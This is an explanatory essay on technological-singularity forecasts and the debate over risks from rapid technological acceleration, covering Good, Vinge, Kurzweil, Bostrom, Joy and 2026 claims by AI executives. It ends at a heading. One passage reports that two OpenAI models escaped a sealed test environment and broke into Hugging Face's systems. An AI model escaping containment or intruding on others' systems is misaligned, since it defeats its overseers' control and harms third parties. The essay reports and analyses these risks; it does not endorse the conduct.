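# Risks from rapid technological acceleration and the credibility of technological-singularity forecasts

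## What a technological singularity is and what has been forecast

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Most forecasters who expect one think artificial intelligence will cause it. Machines would take over the work of designing machines, and each generation would design a better one in less time than the last one took. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, though writers on technology have used it more loosely from the start.

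For more than sixty years, mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed the singularity. In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began to say that it had arrived.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. It appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form people knew. He described the conversation in one sentence, without a date or direct quotation, so it is uncertain which of them supplied the word. The sentence does not mention thinking machines.

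The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a little more money would produce "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, after which science would develop explosively.

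Three years later, Good (1965) developed the sketch into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Under this definition, anyone who accepts that the machine can exist has already accepted that it designs better than its makers. But the explosion also depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which the definition does not settle.

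In the founding text on the intelligence explosion, Good urged people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, and thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He drew an analogy with the gap between humans and animals. Animals adapt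 about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind able to run such trials faster still would open a comparable gap over humans, and that it could also create even more intelligent successors in even less time.

Vinge called this event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and argued that without superhuman intelligence such progress would bring a glut of technical riches but no singularity. He named human extinction as one possible result and doubted it was the most frightening. He also doubted that governments could stop the process, because every advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else take the lead.

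The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based his forecast on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technical progress grows exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Kurzweil also changed the predicted outcome for humans, who in his version escape the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

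### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In one of them, the singularity is the moment when progress starts to slow down. Most of the argument is about three meanings, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each one a modest core claim and a strong claim.

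The first meaning is accelerating change. Technology helps people develop more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and people who expect it to continue at the pace they have experienced will underestimate it. The strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, so that a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate.

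In Vinge's sense, the singularity is a horizon. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and in this view a future in which something smarter produces it will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form of the claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still guess that it will win, which is a weakness in the strong claim.

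Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which minds improve minds in a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, much like a nuclear chain reaction. In present-day terms, AI would speed up AI progress so much that years of advances would take months or less.

Each of these can be true without the others. Change has accelerated for centuries without an intelligence explosion or a superhuman mind, using only human brains. The horizon can occur without acceleration. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. For a long time people notice little, because they are poor at distinguishing levels of subhuman ability. Then the machines pass through the narrow human range and keep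 improving, although their progress never sped up. An intelligence explosion could also follow decades of flat progress, because the feedback loop starts only when machines become good enough at design.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion claim, under which progress would depart from the old curve as soon as machines did the designing. Evidence for one meaning is also not always evidence for another. Falling computer prices are good evidence of acceleration but poor evidence that a machine will redesign itself.

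### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of this literature uses "exponential" to mean "very fast". Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway". The mathematics is less forgiving, and one equation that Sandberg discusses separates the cases:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the level of technology or knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. If φ is 0, the speed never changes, and growth is linear. If φ is 1, the speed rises in proportion to the level, and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the speed rises faster than the level does, and growth is hyperbolic. In the table, all three curves start at 1 with the same initial speed of 0.1 a year.

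| Year | Linear (φ = 0) | Exponential (φ = 1) | Hyperbolic (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | no value |

The exponential curve keeps doubling about every seven years and is finite on every date. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second, and one and a quarter the third. Infinitely many of these shrinking intervals add up to only ten years, so the curve reaches infinity in year 10. Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. The exponent φ does not have to be as high as 2 for this to happen. With φ at 1.1 and the same start, the curve reaches infinity in year 100.

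An exponential curve has no special point. The position of its "knee", where it seems to turn upward, depends on how many years the chart covers. If someone plots the exponential column up to year 50, the curve seems to bend at around year 35. On a chart that runs to year 100, those first 50 years look flat and the bend appears at around year 85. A forecaster who expects steady exponential growth therefore cannot date a singularity from the shape of the curve and has to pick a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain.

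Sandberg found few people, if any, who think a literal infinity is plausible, and he complained that the word "singularity" had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He treats a hyperbola as a description that can fit growth for a while and then fail, often when something important changes. His survey includes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people make more inventions and more inventions feed more people, so population grows in proportion to its own square (the φ = 2 case). World population growth stopped following a hyperbola in the 1970s.

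### The claim that it has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast released on July 25, 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

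Besides Altman, Kahn lists Elon Musk, who had made the same claim in January, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who preferred the phrase "in the foothills of the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments firm Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. The commercial signs at Stripe were a fairly local instance of accelerating change. Sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and new customers earned more than the previous year's had at the same stage.

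Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used a different test in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI makes science move so quickly that people struggle to keep up. Mathematics is close to that point. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs.

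Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman within a week in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that a singularity requires a machine that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and that today's systems do neither. Training fixes a language model's weights, its internal numbers, before anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people start and supply with data, chips and energy. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, because AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

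Their first argument counts against the idea of a program that rewrites itself. It is weaker against Good's scenario, in which a machine designs its successor, because the machine could do that with its own weights frozen. The relevant measure for that scenario is how much of the design work AI does. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But in *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement.

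Good's definition also doesn't depend on a common scale of intelligence, because it requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. But a machine that fails at what children can do doesn't meet that definition. Altman's claim was therefore premature on Good's terms, but on Clark's it is a matter of degree, and a good deal of evidence for it emerged in 2026.

### Three questions and four views

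Someone can expect technological acceleration and think it safe, or think it dangerous but see no use in forecasting it. Good and Vinge both expected superhuman machines, but Good thought human survival depended on them, while Vinge thought they might cause human extinction.

One question is whether fast and weakly governed technical change could cause serious harm, meaning mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. The failure of a company, or even an industry, is far less severe than that. The most extreme form of serious harm is the subject of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

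Governance is weak when nobody has the authority, knowledge or time to change a dangerous course before the damage occurs. Laws may be missing or come too late, or rival states and firms may each fear to stop first. Von Neumann described something like this in *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. Early industry had always had more territory to expand into, which he regarded as a safety factor. By the mid-twentieth century that territory had run out, and technology was advancing in a world he called "undersized and underorganized".

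The other two questions are whether optimistic forecasters of acceleration give such harm too little weight, and whether visions help direct attention to danger. A vision here is a detailed picture of a possible future, offered as a forecast, a promise or a warning.

There are four views on these questions. Optimists such as Kurzweil and Altman believe that acceleration will bring far more good than harm, and that a clear picture of the future helps people to reach it. A second group, which includes some who build the technology, accepts much of the same forecast but sees the speed itself as the danger, and considers a vision of the future most useful as a warning. Sceptics argue that no singularity is coming, because progress runs into limits or because intelligence does not compound as Good supposed, so both the optimism and the alarm rest on a mistake about the trend. The remaining critics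 object to the speculation itself. They say that, whatever the trend turns out to be, focusing on far-off machines draws attention away from the harms that technology is doing now.

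## The optimists' case that accelerating technology will bring more good than harm

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, accepts that the technologies he looks forward to could kill everyone, but he expects the good to far outweigh the harm as long as people build defences about as fast as they create dangers. He bases that judgement on the law of accelerating returns, his forecast of the pace of technology.

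### The law of accelerating returns

The law begins with feedback. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so a better computer shortens the work on the next. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reduces this to two equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W′ is the speed at which that knowledge grows, and a and b are constants:

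V = aW

W′ = bV

Together they give W′ = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth (the φ = 1 case).

Kurzweil thought computer speed per dollar was growing faster than exponentially, a pattern he called a double exponential. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by speed per $1,000. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote. He attributed the rising growth rate to spending, because as computers improve, people spend more on developing them.

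The extra acceleration did not last. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, with a doubling roughly every sixteen months. The formula he fitted in 2001 implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. By his own figures, computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the doublings came more slowly than in 2001, although his formula predicted they would come faster.

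A single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears a physical limit, following an S-curve. Under Kurzweil's law, a new technology then takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to one long exponential. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last, and he expected it to end by 2019.

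He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes have not displaced silicon, and graphics processors and other chips that do many calculations in parallel provided much of the growth instead. This mildly supports the law, which predicts that some successor will emerge but does not specify which. But four past changes of technology are a small sample and do not guarantee a fifth.

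Kurzweil then extends the pattern from computing to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This step is looser than the argument so far, which extrapolates from measurements such as how many calculations a dollar buys. Overall progress has no unit, so the doubling time depends on which inventions the forecaster decides to count.

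### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil predicts when human-level AI will arrive by comparing growth in computing power with the brain's estimated capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In his model, even a brain a thousand times more complex than he assumed would delay the date by only about nine years, and one a million times more complex would delay it by 17.

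He acknowledged that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design, but the language models of the 2020s learned mainly from text.

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since 1999, and the singularity for 2045 since 2005. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose to date the singularity to the year in which new machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. His 2024 book predicts that by 2045 people will have expanded their minds millions of times by connecting them to AI.

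Kurzweil still held both dates in 2026. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he stood by the forecast. "I still predict 2029," he said in a podcast interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, and he added that Elon Musk's date of 2026 was too early. Most people thought the forecast wild in 1999, but it had become one of the more cautious in the field. That is little evidence of his general accuracy, and the 86% figure that admirers quote comes from Kurzweil's own grading of his predictions.

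### His answer to danger

Kurzweil argues that the same research brings both benefits and dangers. The biology that may cure cancer also lets people design pathogens, and in 2001 he thought a routine college laboratory would soon be able to make one more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his account, nanobots, robots no larger than a blood cell, could repair the body from inside. But they would have to copy themselves to be affordable, and if the limits on copying failed, they would endanger every living thing.

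One response is relinquishment, or deciding not to develop a technology because it seems too dangerous, which the computer scientist Bill Joy called for in 2000. Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that only a worldwide totalitarian state could give up whole fields of technology. A government could not cancel nanotechnology as it would a single project, for example, because miniaturization leads to it and a great many teams are working towards it for ordinary commercial reasons.

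He also argued that a ban would make the danger worse, because the least responsible people would continue the work underground while those who might have built the defences lost access to the tools. And it would deny treatment to the sick.

He does accept narrower limits, which he calls fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree never to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. They could also use a "broadcast architecture", in which each device must get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so operators can stop the copying by withholding them. He also accepts temporary moratoriums, like the one biologists observed in 1975 while they drew up rules for gene splicing.

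For everything else, Kurzweil relies on defence, and he cites computer viruses as evidence. When they first appeared, some people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with what he calls an immune system, and the damage has remained a small fraction of the benefit of computers. Kurzweil answers the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this helps his case. People release them more freely because they are mostly harmless, he says, and society would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat.

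Kurzweil's comparison with antivirus defenses is weaker than he makes it. Antivirus companies learn from attacks that have already succeeded somewhere, and the network survives those first infections. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people cannot rely on trial and error against existential risks. He also saw that programmers can respond within days because hardly anyone regulates them, while a new drug must go through years of trials.

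Kurzweil had urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technology, and he wanted faster drug approval and random blood testing around the world to catch new pathogens early. The history of computer viruses shows that defenders kept up in one field, but his claim holds only if governments pay for defences in other fields before a disaster. He trusts them to do so, and his own timetable shows how much depends on it. He expected nanobot-based antivirals to end the period of vulnerability to engineered viruses during the 2020s, but by late 2026 no such treatment existed.

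Kurzweil offered much less protection against AI itself. A broadcast architecture works on nanobots because they are unintelligent, and he conceded that a more intelligent system would always get around barriers built by a less intelligent one. He recommended an open market, in which each step has to win customers, and a society that practises the values it wants its machines to learn. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote. Hibbard's (2005) *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* was among the reviews that agreed, finding the treatment of AI thin compared with the detailed plans for genes and nanobots.

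In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) repeats the market argument but now calls better government and social institutions the most important protection. He admits that military powers have strong reasons to race for superintelligent AI and that a race could lead them to neglect safety. He welcomes the European Union's AI Act and research into getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

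His main precedent is that nuclear war has not happened, although most people around him expected it when he was growing up. We cannot tell from this single case how much of the outcome was due to wisdom and how much to luck. He concludes that he is "cautiously optimistic", but the 2024 book warns that human survival is in question if people fail to meet these challenges.

### Andreessen, Amodei and Altman

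Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, accepts Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns but not most of his caution. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) describes technology and free markets as an engine of endless growth and calls for deliberate acceleration to keep the law going. It lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the slogans of a long campaign to demoralize society. Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls these deaths a form of murder. The manifesto proposes nothing like Kurzweil's programme of defensive research.

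Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more careful than Kurzweil about both speed and danger. Kurzweil imagined scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who would make a century of progress in an hour. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines something similar, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but considers what would slow it down. Cells take time to grow, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and clinical trials need patients and time.

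Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. That would still be an enormous speedup, but his forecast rests on an argument about bottlenecks and does not require any trend to continue. In 2026 he published a companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* praises the essay's openness about the danger but objects that Amodei still treats pushing ahead as the only option.

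In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started but would feel gradual because each wonder soon becomes routine. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to find new things to do, as they had after earlier waves of automation. He proposed first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably as people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

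The rest of that plan depends on the first step. By September 2026 Altman was nervous about rumours that some people thought they had solved alignment well enough to carry on training, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

### The cost of delay

The optimists' most serious moral argument is that caution also causes deaths, because people are dying now of diseases that faster progress might cure. Andreessen's charge of murder is a crude form of this argument. Kurzweil made the same point about drug approval in 2005, when he estimated that each year's delay in heart disease treatments would kill a million Americans. That figure must be too high, because heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans that year, but even a partial cure would have saved many of them.

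The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is better known for his warnings about existential risk, makes the most careful version of this case. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks AI development is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The patient may die during the operation, but without it will die more slowly from the disease.

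His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive has 40 years left. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching lengthens the average life if

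(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that people value a year in the distant future as much as next year. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the threshold falls to 44%, even with the 1,400 years.

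Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Someone with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If launching today carried a 20% risk, waiting a year would reduce that person's chance of a very long life by 2.5% of 80%, or two percentage points. The wait is worth it only if a year of safety work cuts the risk by about two points or more. The table gives results for the same 40 and 1,400 years, without discounting, and with a risk that falls by a fixed share each year.

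| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months | wait 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 1.7 years |
| 90% | wait 26 years | wait 15 years | wait 4.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

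When safety work progresses slowly, launching at once is usually best because waiting gains so little. When it progresses very quickly, any wait is short. The longest waits are best when progress is moderate or the starting risk is extreme. Bostrom concludes that for many settings it is best to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

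The daily death toll and the mortality of 20-year-olds are measured, but the idea that superintelligence would lower everyone's mortality to that of 20-year-olds is an assumption about medicine, with little evidence so far. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports Kurzweil's forecast that, from around 2032, medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. But most of the research is still in cells, animals or early human studies, and much of it is aimed at particular diseases of old age. The risk of catastrophe and the speed of safety progress are also guesses, and depending on which guesses are used, the best time to launch ranges from now to decades away.

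The calculation also counts only people who are alive today. If future generations matter too, extinction is a vastly greater loss, while a delay of a few years does them almost no harm. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that it leaves out future generations and that an overall judgement would need to include them.

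Haggstrom thinks the warning is not enough, because policymakers may act on the part Bostrom chose to publish. He doubts that ordinary people, offered a chance of living to 1,000, would accept even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in 2030. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison chooses the operation and risks only one life, while a company that launches superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Haggstrom argues that the company should first get consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

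## The case that acceleration is itself dangerous

People who think acceleration is dangerous often accept much of Kurzweil's forecast but disagree with him about what happens when powerful inventions arrive close together. They think speed adds a danger beyond those of the individual inventions, because a society that might learn to live with each of them in thirty years might fail to do so in three.

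### Joy's warning

In 1998 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book and felt sure that it understated the danger. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that their products differ from earlier weapons because they could copy themselves, so that one engineered microbe or robot could become billions, while a bomb explodes only once.

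Joy also thought that these technologies would remove most of the obstacles that keep a malicious person from causing a catastrophe. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. He expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that individuals or small groups with the right knowledge could cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments could not confine the work to a secret laboratory, because companies were already pursuing it for profit.

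Joy's worry about speed came from the history of the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and proposed international control to the United Nations within a year, but the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists met to discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy considered about fifteen years too late. He expected even less warning the next time. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bomb, could see its large and difficult final step coming, but a machine or organism that copies itself out of control might appear as suddenly as the first cloned mammal had.

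Kurzweil's answer to such dangers is to build defences. Joy replied that nobody could build them in time, and that they would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Nanomachines that guarded living things against other nanomachines might attack what they were guarding, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw relinquishment, which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as the only realistic alternative. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which were hard to create but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

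The precedent is weak on enforcement, which Joy's proposal depends on. The convention provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Joy admitted that enforcement would be harder for commercial technologies, because inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, compromising some privacy and trade secrets. He also relied on scientists to refuse dangerous work and to report colleagues who did it.

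In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that people cannot judge in advance which technologies to forgo, since they still cannot decide whether cars have been good or bad for society. This is a fair objection to weighing all of a technology's effects. But Joy asked a narrower question: whether a technology could kill nearly everyone. People can answer that about cars without deciding whether cars have been good for society.

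### The reply that society pushes back

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision, writing that he saw the technology clearly but left out the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that redirect it.

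Nuclear power was their main example. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of the reply, cited a physicist's 1940 prediction that uranium would soon heat and light every home. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American power stations by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Regulation, protest and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped slow the industry. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until regulators and consumers turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize was found in other people's grain.

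Brown and Duguid made a similar point about self-replication. Nothing copies itself without a suitable environment, and people can change that environment, as they did by washing their hands and tracking infectious diseases. Brown and Duguid added that a virus that is too efficient kills its hosts and so stops its own spread. This is less reassuring if somebody designed the virus, because an attacker needs only one outbreak, and a disease that kills slowly can spread widely before its victims die.

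Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated fears do harm. Thomas Malthus calculated around 1800 that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. Population actually grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, but his argument helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy's warning would be "self-unfulfilling", by alarming people enough to prevent what he feared.

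Parts of the reply are now out of date. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or learning ability of a five-year-old, and they cited a conference of robotics experts who rated the chance of robots displacing humans at zero out of five. Companies that build AI systems now use them to write most of their code.

The argument about society depends on having time to respond, though not on those forecasts. The opposition to nuclear power grew over decades. Brown and Duguid's other model, the American institutions created in response to the upheavals of industrialization, from antitrust law to civil-rights organizations, took about a generation to form. They recognized the importance of time when they wrote that delay and hesitation can be useful "particularly when speed is part of the problem". Their answer to Joy is convincing if institutions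 have years to respond to a dangerous technology, and less convincing the less time they have.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a world in which continued invention leads to disaster by default. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Seven years later, Bostrom also wrote about the deaths that delay would cause.

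Bostrom illustrates the luck with nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know that a bomb would require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In today's population that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

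Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or the death of 15% of the world's population. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share.

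Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals bring it about | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many people gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
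| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-meaning people go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Bostrom gives a real example of the sort of mistake that could cause the last kind. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 6 megatons of TNT, but the explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. In 1942 scientists had needed another calculation to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that one was correct.

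Bostrom rejects halting all invention as a way to protect a vulnerable world. He argues that a halt would be almost impossible to achieve and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He supports differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, governments could discourage research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium while they fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This gives society more time, but it fails if destruction remains easier than protection. He also expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the first type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

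Bostrom is left with two general remedies, intensive policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. Policing citizens would not stop states from attacking each other, so the world would also need an authority that could overrule any state. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower would be enough.

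Bostrom concedes that these remedies are dangerous too, since total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and a bad ideology could capture a world government, with no rival state left to show people an alternative. A permanent world tyranny would fit the definition of an existential catastrophe. He argues that anyone weighing the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance should consider the hypothesis. He does not endorse the programme or claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

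If the urn contains a black ball, drawing more slowly only delays reaching it, but that delay matters because protection takes time to build. A treaty can take decades to negotiate and a surveillance system years to install, while the warning could be as short as hours or days if, for instance, a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Faster invention leaves less time to build defences between draws. But it could also deliver protective inventions sooner, so the hypothesis alone does not show that a slower world would be safer overall.

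### A century in ten years

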